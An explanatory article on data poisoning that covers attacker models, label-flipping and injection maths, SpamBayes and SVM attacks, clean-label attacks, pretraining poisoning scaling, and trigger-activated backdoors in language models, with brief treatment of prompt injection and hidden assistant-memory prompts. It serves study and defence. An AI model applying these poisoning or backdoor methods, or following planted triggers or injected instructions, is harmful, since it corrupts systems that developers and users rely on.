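# Data poisoning of training and tuning sets

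## What data poisoning is and how training data shapes a model

Data poisoning means deliberately changing a machine-learning model's training data to change how the finished model behaves. The attacker adds examples to the data, or alters, relabels or deletes existing ones, and never has to touch the model itself. The poisoned model may make more mistakes, have hidden behaviour triggered by a particular word or pattern, or favour an answer the attacker prefers. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. The problem has become more pressing with large language models, because their developers gather training text from all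 over the open web.

### How a model learns from examples

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training determines those values. In the simplest case, each training example pairs an input with a label, such as an email with the label "spam" or "not spam". The model turns the input into a prediction, usually a probability for each possible label. A loss function then compares the prediction with the label and produces a number, the loss, which is higher the worse they match. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label in the data. This loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 90% and about 4.6 if it is 1%.

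Then comes the update. For every weight, the training program works out which way a small change would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly that way:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

The program repeats this over batch after batch of examples. Most single examples have little lasting effect on the model. A change lasts when many examples push the model towards it, or when a few do and no others push against it.

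This procedure does not depend on whether a label is true or who supplied it. Training on an email marked "not spam" adjusts the weights towards predicting "not spam" in the same way whether a careful reviewer or the spammer labelled it.

Language models learn in the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself. The training program has the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, then uses the token that follows as the label. So whoever writes a web page that ends up in the training set has written both the inputs and the labels for that text.

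### The stages of training and their data

A chatbot goes through several rounds of training, each on different data. The table below follows the pipeline that Vassilev and colleagues draw for InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI. The last column shows the form poison would take at each stage.

| Stage | Data | What the updates favour | What a poisoned example would be |
|---|---|---|---|
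| Pretraining | Raw internet text, huge in quantity and low in quality | Predicting the next token | A web page or other document |
| Supervised tuning | Prompts paired with good responses, few and carefully made | Producing the given response to the prompt | A prompt with a response of the attacker's choosing |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one marked better | The better answer over the worse one | A pair with the marks swapped |
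| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, plus some means of scoring the model's own answers | Answers that score highly | A prompt with a false score or a wrong answer key |

The last two stages can be done in more than one way. InstructGPT's developers first trained a separate reward model on human comparisons, then used its scores for reinforcement learning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model trained on, describes two newer methods. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as checking a maths answer against the known solution.

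Real pipelines have more steps than the table shows. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, describes two further stages between pretraining and supervised tuning: midtraining and an extension to longer texts. The order also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of open models before and after post-training (everything that follows pretraining), lists preference optimization before reinforcement learning for OLMo 2 but after it for Apertus 1.5. One branch of OLMo 3 skips supervised tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. These differences matter for poisoning because the same bad preference pair may be followed by a whole stage of training in one model and by less in another.

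### The definition, and the mixture behind it

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which someone adds examples to the training data or changes existing ones. Their glossary has a looser definition, which requires only that the adversary control part of the training data. Neither definition mentions deletion, but ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* includes it. Deletion belongs in the definition because someone who removes every complaint about a product from a dataset can skew a model about as effectively as someone who adds praise.

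Researchers often write the poisoned data as a mixture:

P_e = (1 − e)P + eQ

Here P is the distribution of clean examples, Q is the distribution of the attacker's examples, and e is the poison rate, the poisoned share of the training data. At e = 0.01, one draw in a hundred comes from Q. Statisticians call this mixture Huber contamination, after Peter Huber's 1964 work, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses it to introduce poisoning. The poison rate can be a share of examples or of tokens, and the two can differ a lot when the poisoned documents are unusually long or short.

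Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the loss that training minimises as the same mixture:

L_e(w) = (1 − e)L_P(w) + eL_Q(w)

where w stands for the weights, L_P for the average loss on clean examples and L_Q for the average loss on poisoned ones. In words, training looks for weights that fit both sets of examples at once, with each set counting in proportion to its share.

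Suppose a model has a single weight, which it uses as its guess for a number. Its loss is the squared error, and clean examples average 0. The best weight is then the average of the data. If 1% of the examples are poison with the value 100, the best weight moves from 0 to 1. If the poison has the value 10,000, it moves to 100. The poisoning rate e is the same in both cases, so e alone is a poor measure of how much harm an attack does. The harm also depends on the loss. With absolute error, the best weight would be the median, which would hardly have moved.

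For a model with many weights, Halder and colleagues work out what a small dose does, provided that the losses are smooth and clean training has a well-defined best solution w_0:

w_e − w_0 ≈ −e H⁻¹g

The vector g is the slope of the poison loss at w_0, which gives the direction in which the poison pulls the weights. The matrix H is the curvature of the clean loss. The weights move furthest in directions where the clean loss is flat, because moving that way barely raises the loss on clean examples. The shift grows in proportion to e, while the extra loss on clean data grows only with e². At a poison rate of 1%, those factors are 0.01 and 0.0001, which suggests how poison could change a model while barely affecting its ordinary test scores. But Halder and colleagues derive the square law partly to show that real pretraining departs from it. In their own runs, the damage to clean performance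 followed a power of e that was not a whole number.

The mixture also simplifies the attacker by giving each example an independent chance e of coming from Q, so the number of poisoned examples is random. With 10,000 examples and e = 0.01, the expected number is 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026), a paper on prediction intervals, compares this with a scheme that replaces an exact share of the examples, and finds that its analysis still applies once the random fluctuation is removed.

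A more serious limit is that the attacker has to fix Q in advance. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) proves that a "malicious" adversary, who chooses each corrupted example as its turn comes, can reproduce anything a Huber adversary can do, so a learning method that withstands the malicious adversary also withstands the Huber one. The formula also doesn't cover deletion. The term (1 − e)P keeps some of every kind of clean example, so it can't describe an attacker who removes one kind completely.

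### What the attacker can do, know and want

Most research assumes that the attacker has access only to the data. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), a typical example on backdoors in image classifiers, the attacker may replace a set fraction of the training images but has no influence over the model's architecture or the training procedure. Control over the data varies, since someone who posts a web page can only add examples, while someone with write access to a stored dataset can also alter, relabel or delete existing ones.

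Attackers differ in their control over labels. In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker targeting a malware detector may be able to supply files but not labels, because anyone can submit a file to the platforms that collect suspicious software, while antivirus signatures or some other outside process supplies the label. The attacker must then use clean-label poisoning, which relies on examples whose labels look correct to a human reviewer.

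Attacks range from "white-box", where the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings, to "black-box", where the attacker knows almost nothing about them. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they are useful for testing a defence against the worst case. Someone who plants text on the open web is probably closer to a black-box attacker. They may guess that a crawler will pick up the page, but not know whether the developer's filters will keep it.

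As for goals, this is where the three effects from the opening come apart:

- **Lower accuracy.** The attacker wants the model to do badly in general. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) states the problem formally: change at most a share e of the training points so that the resulting model performs as poorly as possible on fresh test data. Vassilev and colleagues call this an availability attack, since a bad enough model is as useless as one that is offline.
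- **A backdoor.** The model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, then does what the attacker intended. This usually takes two acts, one during training to plant the behaviour and one later to present the trigger.
- **A skewed output.** The model gives the attacker's preferred answer on some chosen inputs or subject, with no secret trigger needed. An ordinary user who asks about that subject gets the slanted answer.

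Vassilev and colleagues also list leaking private data and defeating a model's safety restrictions among the aims of poisoning. An attacker can pursue either aim through a backdoor, so neither needs a separate mechanism.

### Accidents and honest mistakes

Plenty of training data is wrong without anyone having attacked it, because reviewers get tired and web pages contain errors. These mistakes also form a Q with some rate e in the mixture, and training handles them the same way as poisoned examples. But an attacker can make all the wrong examples err in the same direction, whereas honest mistakes tend to scatter.

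*From Approximation to Emergence* shows that an attacker can shift even an average by something on the order of e√d, where e is the fraction of examples corrupted and d is the number of features. Suppose 1% of a million examples are corrupted, and each example has 10,000 independent features with a typical spread of 1. If the corrupted points are no further from the centre than genuine ones but all lie on the same side, they move the average by about 1. If they lie at the same distance in random directions, they mostly cancel out and move it by about 0.01.

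Honestly collected data can still skew a model's errors in one direction if it underrepresents some group of people. ITPro gives the example of Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software, which in 2018 falsely matched 28 members of the US Congress, disproportionately lawmakers of colour, with criminals. Vassilev and colleagues leave such failures out of their taxonomy because no adversary is involved. For a similar reason, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats hallucination, a model's confident statement of something false, as mainly a reliability problem.

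### Attacks on a model already in use

Other attacks target the inputs a model receives after training rather than the training data. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the model produces the wrong output, for instance by changing a few pixels of a picture. In prompt injection, someone inserts instructions into the text that a language model processes. The instructions may come from the user, or from a third party who has hidden them in a web page or email that the model will process.

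The attack that is hardest to separate from data poisoning targets the documents a model retrieves. Many systems search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and give them to the model, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who plants a false document in the collection can steer the answers. Researchers often call this "knowledge base poisoning", but Vassilev and colleagues classify it as indirect prompt injection. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same boundary, excluding attacks that work through prompts or retrieved content because they never update the model's weights.

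Removing the planted document from the store keeps later searches from finding it, but if a poisoned document is removed from a training set, the model already trained on it stays the same until someone retrains or repairs it.

The term "data poisoning" is used more loosely in everyday writing. ITPro's article on data poisoning includes what Microsoft calls "AI recommendation poisoning", in which companies hide prompts behind "summarise with AI" buttons so that a user's assistant will remember and favour their brand. Microsoft found 50 distinct examples from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. This kind of assistant memory is stored text, so the practice is closer to prompt injection than to data poisoning. It could become data poisoning if a developer later trained on those conversations and the companies had planned for that. Tampering directly with a model's weights or training code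 is a separate attack. Vassilev and colleagues call it model poisoning, and Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) also distinguishes it from data poisoning.

### Hard cases

Training data that makes a model worse counts as poisoning only if someone intended it to affect a model. Suppose someone jokingly posts advice on a forum that is too absurd for any reader to follow, a crawler collects the post, and a model later presents the advice as serious. This is an accident, because the author was writing for people. If the author had posted the same words hoping that a model would learn from them, it would be poisoning, even though the resulting weights would be identical.

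An artist who subtly alters pictures before publishing them, so that any model trained on them learns the wrong thing, is poisoning data, because the alteration is deliberate and intended to change a model. This is true even though the artist owns the pictures, has not broken into anything, and has a motive many people would sympathise with. Calling an act poisoning in this sense does not imply that it was wrong. Vassilev and colleagues call the software for this "data poisoning tools", while noting that its makers created it to help artists protect their copyright.

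A contractor who labels carelessly produces label noise, however bad the labels are and even if the errors follow a pattern. For example, a contractor who always ticks the first of two answers could teach a model to prefer whatever tends to come first, which might look like an attack from the data alone. It would be an attack if a competitor were paying the contractor to tick the wrong box.

The user who tunes their own copy of a model to misbehave is the hardest of the four to classify. They chose the data in order to change the model, so on a literal reading they have poisoned it. Vassilev and colleagues instead call this "fine-tuning circumvention" and group it with misuse, alongside other attacks by people who control the model. That seems right, because poisoning requires someone who trains on the data, or relies on the resulting model, without knowing what the data contains, and here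 nobody is deceived about that. The case is less clear when the user uploads harmful examples to a company's tuning service and the company runs the training. Li and colleagues, in their survey of fine-tuning, count that as an attack through the tuning interface, while Vassilev and colleagues still treat this kind of access as a form of control over the model. If the user publishes the tuned copy as an ordinary, helpful model, whoever downloads it is deceived, but through a tampered model rather than through poisoned data.

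Tuning can also do unintended damage. Li and colleagues found in their own experiments that entirely benign examples can weaken the safety training of an instruction-tuned model. A firm that only wanted a better customer-service bot might end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests. The damage would be accidental, but the firm would need to make much the same repair as if someone had poisoned its data.

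A defence that copes well with accidental errors in training data can still fail against deliberate poisoning, because an attacker may study the filter and adapt to it, which a careless contractor won't do. A developer who finds a model behaving strangely can't tell from its weights alone whether someone intended the behaviour. The developer has to start from the behaviour itself, and will often need records of where the data came from to find out whether it was deliberate.

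## Lowering accuracy with mislabelled and injected examples

An attacker's simplest goal is to make the model wrong more often. A toy spam filter can show how poisoning does this. The filter scores each message by how much it resembles spam and blocks everything above a threshold, which is the only thing it learns. The threshold is the midpoint between the mean score of 100 legitimate training messages and the mean score of 100 spam training messages. These means are 2 and 8, so the threshold is 5. If the scores of new legitimate messages are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and those of new spam evenly between 5 and 11, the filter makes no mistakes.

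### Flipped labels and injected messages

An attacker who can edit labels marks 25 spam messages of score 8 as legitimate. The legitimate class now has 125 messages, with a mean score of (100 × 2 + 25 × 8) / 125 = 3.2. If the spam mean stays at 8, the threshold rises to 5.6, and a tenth of new spam gets through.

An attacker who can write messages does better. Adding 25 messages of score 20, labelled legitimate, brings the legitimate mean to 5.6 and the threshold to 6.8. Now 30% of new spam gets through, for the same number of poisoned examples. The reason is that a mean moves in proportion to how far away the new points lie. Someone who flips labels has to make do with the scores that real spam happens to have, while someone who writes a message can choose its score. With 25 added messages of score s,

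threshold = 5 + 0.1(s − 2)

so a score of 62 would lift the threshold to 11 and let all the spam through. A single message could do the same if it scored 1,214. This only works if scores have no ceiling. On a scale that stopped at 11, the best injection would reach 5.9, which is little better than flipping.

The choice of which labels to flip matters too. Suppose the training spam is also spread evenly between 5 and 11. Flipping the 25 highest-scoring spam messages gives a threshold of 5.45. Flipping the 25 lowest does more damage, giving a threshold of 5.75, because it also raises the mean of the remaining spam. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a method by Xiao and Eckert for systematically choosing the flips that most increase a classifier's error.

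Replacing the two means with medians removes most of the attacker's advantage. Suppose the 100 genuine legitimate messages are spread evenly from 0 to 4, and the spam median stays at 8. Adding 25 messages that score higher than all of these makes the 63rd genuine message the median, at a score of 2.5. The threshold becomes 5.25 whether the added messages score 8, 20 or 100.

| Poison | Threshold from means | Spam let through | Threshold from medians | Spam let through |
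|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0% | 5 | 0% |
| 25 spam messages of score 8 relabelled | 5.6 | 10% | 5.25 | 4% |
| 25 messages of score 20 added as legitimate | 6.8 | 30% | 5.25 | 4% |
| 25 messages of score 100 added as legitimate | 14.8 | 100% | 5.25 | 4% |

To push the median-based threshold past 6, the attacker would have to add about as many messages as there are genuine ones. Robust training is a family of defences built on the same idea of limiting how much any one example can affect the result. However, a median also discounts genuine messages with extreme scores, which are sometimes the informative ones.

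### The attacker's problem in two levels

The filter's owner picks the threshold that best fits the data, and the attacker picks the data knowing that the owner will do this. Written out for any model, the attacker's problem is:

choose D_p to maximise L_val(w*), where w* is the w that minimises L_train(w; D ∪ D_p)

D is the clean training data, D_p is the poison, L_train is the training loss, and L_val is the loss on clean examples the attacker has set aside to measure the damage. The inner problem is ordinary training, and its solution changes with each candidate poison the attacker considers in the outer problem. Without a limit on D_p, such as a maximum number of points or a maximum score, the problem may have no finite solution.

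In the toy filter, the inner problem has an exact solution because the mean minimizes the total squared distance to the data. The attacker can therefore calculate the best s directly from the formula.

Sometimes a real system is nearly as easy. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes gives every word a score based on how often the word turns up in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the most telling words in a message. Before smoothing, the score of a word w is

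P(w) = (share of spam containing w) / (share of spam containing w + share of legitimate mail containing w)

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but that the filter would always train on it as spam. This rules out the attack on the toy filter, which needs messages labelled legitimate, but the attacker can still make legitimate mail look like spam until the user gives up on the filter. A word's score does not depend on the other words in the attack email, and raising it never lowers a message's spam score. The best attack email therefore contains every word that might appear in the victim's future mail. An attacker who knows only the victim's language would include roughly a whole dictionary.

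This works so well because most words in a dictionary are rare, and rare words have few clean examples to offset the poisoned ones. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that appears in 10 legitimate messages and no spam has a score of 0. Adding 101 dictionary emails raises its score to about 0.91, because 101 spam messages now contain it. The same emails raise the score of a word found in 1,000 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages only from about 0.05 to 0.13.

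With 101 attack emails added to 10,000 training messages, or about 1%, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack used a list of 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups, which did more damage than a standard English dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. Counting messages understates how much of the training data was poisoned. Nelson and colleagues point out that 204 attack emails, about 2% of the messages, held 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original dataset, which put the poison rate at about 86% by tokens.

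### Following the gradient

For most models no formula gives the best poison, and the attacker has to improve it step by step. Training lowers a loss by adjusting weights while the data stays fixed. The attacker raises a loss by adjusting a poisoned example x, with the extra complication that the weights respond. By the chain rule,

effect of x on the damage = (effect of the weights on L_val) × (effect of x on w*)

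The first factor is an ordinary gradient. The second can be found without retraining from scratch for every possible change. At the trained weights the gradient of the training loss is zero. If the attacker moves x slightly, that gradient is no longer zero at the old weights, and the weights have to move to make it zero again. For a smooth loss, the movement is

effect of x on w* = −H⁻¹ × (effect of x on the gradient of the training loss)

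where H is the curvature of the training loss. The same inverse curvature set the size of the shift in the formula for a small dose of poison. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that raises L_val, retrains, and repeats. Large neural networks rarely reach an exact minimum, so *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* instead takes the gradient through the training run itself.

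*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes an attack that adds a crafted example to the training set of a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible between them. Only the training points at the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side affect where the boundary goes. The attack copies a genuine example, flips the copy's label, and then alters the copy in small steps that increase the SVM's error, updating the SVM after each step. It stops when the error no longer grows.

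Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0), with 100 images in each training set. In the runs they show, adding one image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The starting image, a genuine digit with the wrong label, did much less harm, so most of the damage came from optimising the image rather than changing its label. During optimisation, a 7 labelled as a 1 gradually straightened at the bottom until it looked more like a 1, which would make the false label harder for a reviewer to spot.

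The attacker's search may settle on a poor attack point because the damage has many local peaks. A point that starts too close to the edge of the class whose label it carries can drift to where it no longer affects the SVM, and small steps then make no difference. With a straight-line boundary, the damage can keep growing as the point moves outwards, as the toy filter's threshold did, so Biggio and colleagues had to limit how far the point could move.

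They also assumed that the attacker knew the training data. They called this assumption generally unrealistic and suggested that a real attacker could use similar data instead. With only 100 training images, the results varied a lot from run to run. The experiment is good evidence that choosing a poisoned example carefully can matter more than its label, but much weaker evidence of what one image in a hundred would do to a large modern model.

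### A limit for every learning method

These attacks exploit particular learning methods, and a better method might resist them. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved how far any improvement could go. In their model, each training example is genuine with probability 1 − b. With probability b, an attacker who knows the true rule and the state of the learning algorithm replaces it with anything at all. To guarantee an error rate below e on clean data, a learner needs

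b < e / (1 + e)

A learner can keep its error to 10% only if the attacker controls less than about 9.1% of the examples, and to 1% only if the attacker controls less than about 0.99%. This limit holds for all but very simple sets of possible rules, regardless of the learner's computing power or the amount of data it has.

A spam filter can illustrate the proof. Suppose letters are always legitimate and scams are always spam, but the filter has to learn whether invoices or newsletters are spam. Under rule A, invoices are legitimate and newsletters are spam. Under rule B, it is the other way round. Under either rule, letters make up 90% of legitimate mail and scams make up 90% of spam. The remaining 10% of each is either invoices or newsletters, depending on the rule.

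Suppose now that the attacker controls one training example in 11, which is e / (1 + e) for e = 0.1. If rule A is true, the attacker supplies newsletters labelled legitimate and invoices labelled spam. On average, 11 messages labelled legitimate then consist of 9 letters, 1 genuine invoice and 1 planted newsletter. If rule B is true, the attacker supplies invoices labelled legitimate and newsletters labelled spam, and the mix is the same, except that the newsletter is genuine and the invoice is planted. The messages labelled spam also match. No learner can tell the two cases apart, however many examples it sees, so whatever it decides can be wrong on 10% of mail.

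The attacker in this proof only puts false labels on real kinds of message, so flipping labels is enough to reach the limit if the attacker can choose which messages to mislabel. Random mislabelling is far weaker. In the toy filter, swapping the labels of 25 average spam messages and 25 average legitimate ones changes the means to 6.5 and 3.5 but leaves the threshold at 5. More generally, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach any desired accuracy under random label noise, as long as the noise rate stays clearly below one half. More data averages out random errors, but it doesn't help against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data.

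The limit is the least error that the best learner can guarantee in the worst case. An ordinary learner can do much worse, as the SVM did with one bad image in 101, so 1% poison can cause more than about 1% error. The limit also does not imply that every 1% attack will succeed. The proof requires disputed messages that make up a tenth of each class, and a task with two well-separated classes may be much easier to defend.

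The limit also doesn't guarantee that a practical learner can get close to it. Kearns and Li show that a rule that disagrees with as few training examples as possible does well when b is below e/4 and the sample is large enough, but finding that rule may take an exhaustive search. Finally, because e is an average over ordinary inputs, a filter could satisfy the bound easily and still fail on one particular message, or on every message that contains a secret word.

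### Clean-label attacks on a single target

Some attackers want that kind of narrow failure. A contractor, for example, might want a customer's mail filter to block a rival's bid but handle the rest of the customer's mail as usual. An attacker can't poison the toy filter this precisely. To block a legitimate message with a score of 3, they would have to lower the threshold below 3, which would also block the quarter of legitimate mail that scores higher. A model with more adjustable parts gives the attacker more ways to target a single message.

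SpamBayes scores every word, so the attacker can raise the scores of only the words likely to appear in the bid, such as the rival's name and products. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 legitimate target messages and an inbox of 5,000. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of a target's words was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targets. This is clean-label poisoning, since the attack emails are spam and are correctly labelled. Nelson and colleagues also tried rejecting any email that made the filter less accurate on other mail. That caught all the dictionary emails but could not distinguish the focused ones from ordinary spam, because their effect was on a message that had not arrived yet.

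In 2018 Shafahi and colleagues, in *Poison Frogs!*, described a clean-label attack on image classifiers. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and its last layer separates the classes according to those features. The attacker chooses a target image t, which the model will meet later, and an ordinary base image b from the class that the model should mistake it for. The attacker then looks for a poisoned image p that minimises

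‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + c‖p − b‖²

where f gives the features and c sets the balance between the two terms. The first term makes p resemble the target as far as the network is concerned. The second makes it resemble the base image to a human.

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that its features in the network are close to those of a particular picture of a fish. The altered picture still looks like a dog, and a reviewer correctly labels it "dog". When the network learns that label, its decision boundary moves, and the fish picture can end up on the dog side as well. The attacker doesn't have to alter the fish picture or control any labels.

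The attack is easiest when the victim takes an existing network and retrains only its last layer. The features then stay fixed, and one poisoned image can be enough. If the victim retrains the whole network, the features of the poisoned image p and the target image t can become less similar during training, so the attacker needs more poisoned images. The attacker also needs access to the victim's network, or to one with similar features.

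An attacker who targets a single example maximises L_val on that example alone, rather than on clean examples in general as in an attack on overall accuracy. A developer who watches the test score may notice an attack on overall accuracy but will almost certainly miss a single-target one, since one wrong picture among thousands barely changes the average. Backdoors are hard to notice for the same reason, but single-target poisoning has no trigger and works on only one input.

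### Damage to language models in pretraining

Broad damage to a language model shows up as higher perplexity on ordinary text. In September 2026, Halder and colleagues measured how perplexity rises with the poison rate. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, similar in design to the open OLMo family, on web text. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same architecture, number of training tokens and training schedule.

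The poisoned documents were short chats. The user's turn contained a fixed marker made of an unusual character, and the assistant's reply was either random characters or a French translation of the start of an English document. Halder and colleagues inserted these chats at random places among the clean documents, without removing any, until the poison reached a set number of tokens. The poison rate is therefore the poison's share of all tokens, so adding poison equal to 5% of the clean tokens gives a rate of 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8%.

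They measured damage on clean text as

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

so a rise in perplexity from 20 to 21 is a Δ of 0.05. Across the rates they tried, the results roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C × e^a, where e is the poison rate and a is not a whole number. If a were 1, doubling the poison rate would double the damage. If a were 2, it would quadruple it, and at 1.5 it would multiply it by about 2.8.

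Both a and C changed during training, and both were higher for larger models at the end of their planned training. This does not settle whether larger models are more fragile, because a higher C means more damage, but a higher a means the damage shrinks faster as the poison rate falls. At low rates, the second effect could outweigh the first. The largest model is also hard to compare with the others because its listed budget of 39.9 billion tokens is twice what the paper's formula gives.

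Halder and colleagues did not choose their poison to do as much harm as possible, so their results are weak evidence of the most harm an attacker could do at the same rate. The marker may also have reduced the damage, since a model could learn to produce gibberish mainly after the marker, which the clean test text presumably lacks. The researchers used higher poison rates than studies of backdoors do, and they did not report whether the models learned the poisoned behaviour, which is a separate question from how much damage the poison did. For backdoors, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data.

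### Why the exponent is a puzzle

The fractional exponent is surprising because the square law for smooth losses would give a = 2. That law holds because clean training has brought the model to a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, so a small change in the parameters raises the loss in proportion to the square of the change's size.

Halder and colleagues prove a more general version. If the losses are smooth enough to write as power series, and the clean optimum is a minimum that curves upwards in every direction, then only whole-number powers of e can appear, and the first power drops out. A fractional exponent means at least one of these assumptions fails.

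One of them clearly fails in real training, which stops before the model reaches the minimum of the loss. Away from the minimum, a small step can raise the loss in proportion to its length, which adds a term in e to the term in e². Halder and colleagues accept this but argue that it cannot explain the exponents of the stronger models.

The argument is not conclusive. Suppose the damage is Ae + Be². On logarithmic scales, the slope of this curve rises gradually from 1 to 2, passing 1.5 where the two terms are equal. Over a limited range of poison rates, and with some noise, the curve could look much like a straight line with a fractional slope. Experiments over a wider range would help to distinguish the two.

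### Heavy tails as an explanation

Halder and colleagues look for the missing factor in heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are rare but common enough to carry much of the information. They build a simple regression model in which the chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means a heavier tail. The learner caps each example's contribution at τ.

The toy spam filter can also cap scores. If it counts every score above 10 as 10, then 25 injected messages of score 20 raise the threshold to only 5.8 instead of 6.8. But if some legitimate messages in the clean data score 50, the cap distorts the clean average too. Raising the cap preserves more of the real information but lets injected messages shift the threshold further.

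In the regression model, the attacker's examples grow with the cap and always take advantage of it. When clean data is plentiful, the information lost to the cap shrinks as τ^(−(q−1)), while the influence of the poison grows as eτ. The learner does best where the two are about equal, at a τ of around e^(−1/q). Since the extra error depends on the square of the remaining distortion, it grows as

e^(2 − 2/q)

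The power is fractional because the best cap depends on the poison rate. The exponent is about 1.33 for q = 3 and approaches the smooth value of 2 as the tail gets lighter.

When the number of examples is only comparable to the number of features, a feature may have just a few clean examples, and one poisoned example can overwhelm them. The poison rate then determines how many features are ruined, whereas with plentiful data it determines the size of a small shift in each one. The exponent becomes q/(q + 2). For q = 2, it is 0.5, compared with 1 when data is plentiful, so cutting the poison rate a hundredfold would reduce the damage only tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Simulations of the regression model matched both exponents, which is good evidence that the mathematics is right but not that language models behave this way.

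The link to language models takes several more assumptions. Training corrects the weights quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones, so stopping after a time T leaves the flattest directions largely unlearned. Halder and colleagues treat this as a kind of cap, with T in the role of τ. If a model has enough very flat directions, the clean error still to be removed falls as T^(−β) while the influence of the poison grows as T^γ. Balancing them gives

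a = 2β / (β + γ)

With β = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, for instance, a is 1.5.

In this account too, the damage after any fixed amount of training is a sum of terms in e and e². The fractional law appears only when the training time is close to the point where the e and e² terms balance, and that point changes with the poison rate. Halder and colleagues assume that their runs were near it. They have some direct evidence for the flat directions from a 168-million-parameter model trained on up to 3 billion tokens, although they mark part of the measured range as unreliable. They call the heavy tail a modelling hypothesis and leave its connection to real training open.

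They also warn that the power law may not hold at very small poison rates, because the exponent could change once poisoned examples become rare relative to the model's effective size. An attacker who can plant only a few web pages would be working at those rates, so extending the fitted line to them could give the wrong estimate of the damage.

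## Backdoors that a trigger switches on

Unlike a single-target attack, a backdoor can affect any input to which the attacker adds the trigger.

### An exact definition

Let f₀ be a model trained on clean data, and let f be the same model trained with the poison included. Let T(x) be the input x with the trigger added, and a(x) the output the attacker wants. Then f has a backdoor if

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) on ordinary inputs, and

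f(T(x)) = a(x), where f₀(T(x)) is something else

This is close to the definition that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used for image classifiers in *BadNets*. *BadNets* required only that the backdoored model be accurate enough on a held-out test for its user to accept it. The two models didn't have to agree on every ordinary input, since even two clean training runs would produce models that differ on some.

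The second condition includes f₀ because a trigger can also cause errors in an honestly trained model. In one of Gu and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a sticky note, placed on traffic signs. The square cut the honestly trained network's accuracy from 90% to 82%. The backdoored network's accuracy on signs with the square was 1.3%, so the backdoor caused most, but not all, of its errors.

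The attacker's output a(x) can be the same for every input or depend on the input. The trigger doesn't have to be a fixed word or picture. Li and colleagues list triggers such as long templates, topics, and cues that carry over between languages, and argue that a trigger is better understood as a conditional pattern than as a single string. They distinguish backdoors from a general weakening of safety training, which needs no trigger.

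### Three measures, and what ordinary testing misses

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used three measures to evaluate a backdoor that makes a language model switch from English to German. The attack success rate was the share of outputs that switched language when the trigger was present. Clean accuracy was the share that stayed in English when the trigger was absent. Near-trigger accuracy was the share that stayed in English when the prompt contained something that only resembled the trigger. An attacker who wants a precise, hidden backdoor needs all three to be high.

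Most other studies use "clean accuracy" to mean how well the model does its ordinary task, which is a stricter test. Under Souly and colleagues' definition, a model would score 100% if it answered every clean prompt in English, even if every answer was wrong.

The table below uses the stricter meaning and gives invented figures for four versions of a spam filter. The attacker wants spam to get through if it contains the phrase "blue heron". The near-trigger test uses spam containing "grey heron".

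| Filter (invented results) | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Near-trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not poisoned | 98.0% | 2% | 98% |
| Precise backdoor | 97.9% | 99% | 98% |
| Loose backdoor | 97.8% | 99% | 40% |
| Damaged, no backdoor | 80.0% | 20% | 80% |

An ordinary test measures only what is in the clean accuracy column. On 10,000 messages, the unpoisoned filter and the one with the precise backdoor differ by 10 mistakes. A score near 98% on a test of that size has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, or 14 mistakes, so the developer can't tell the two filters apart. A larger test would hardly help, because ordinary messages so rarely contain the trigger. If "blue heron" occurs in one ordinary message in a million, a test of 10,000 messages has about a 1% chance of including it even once.

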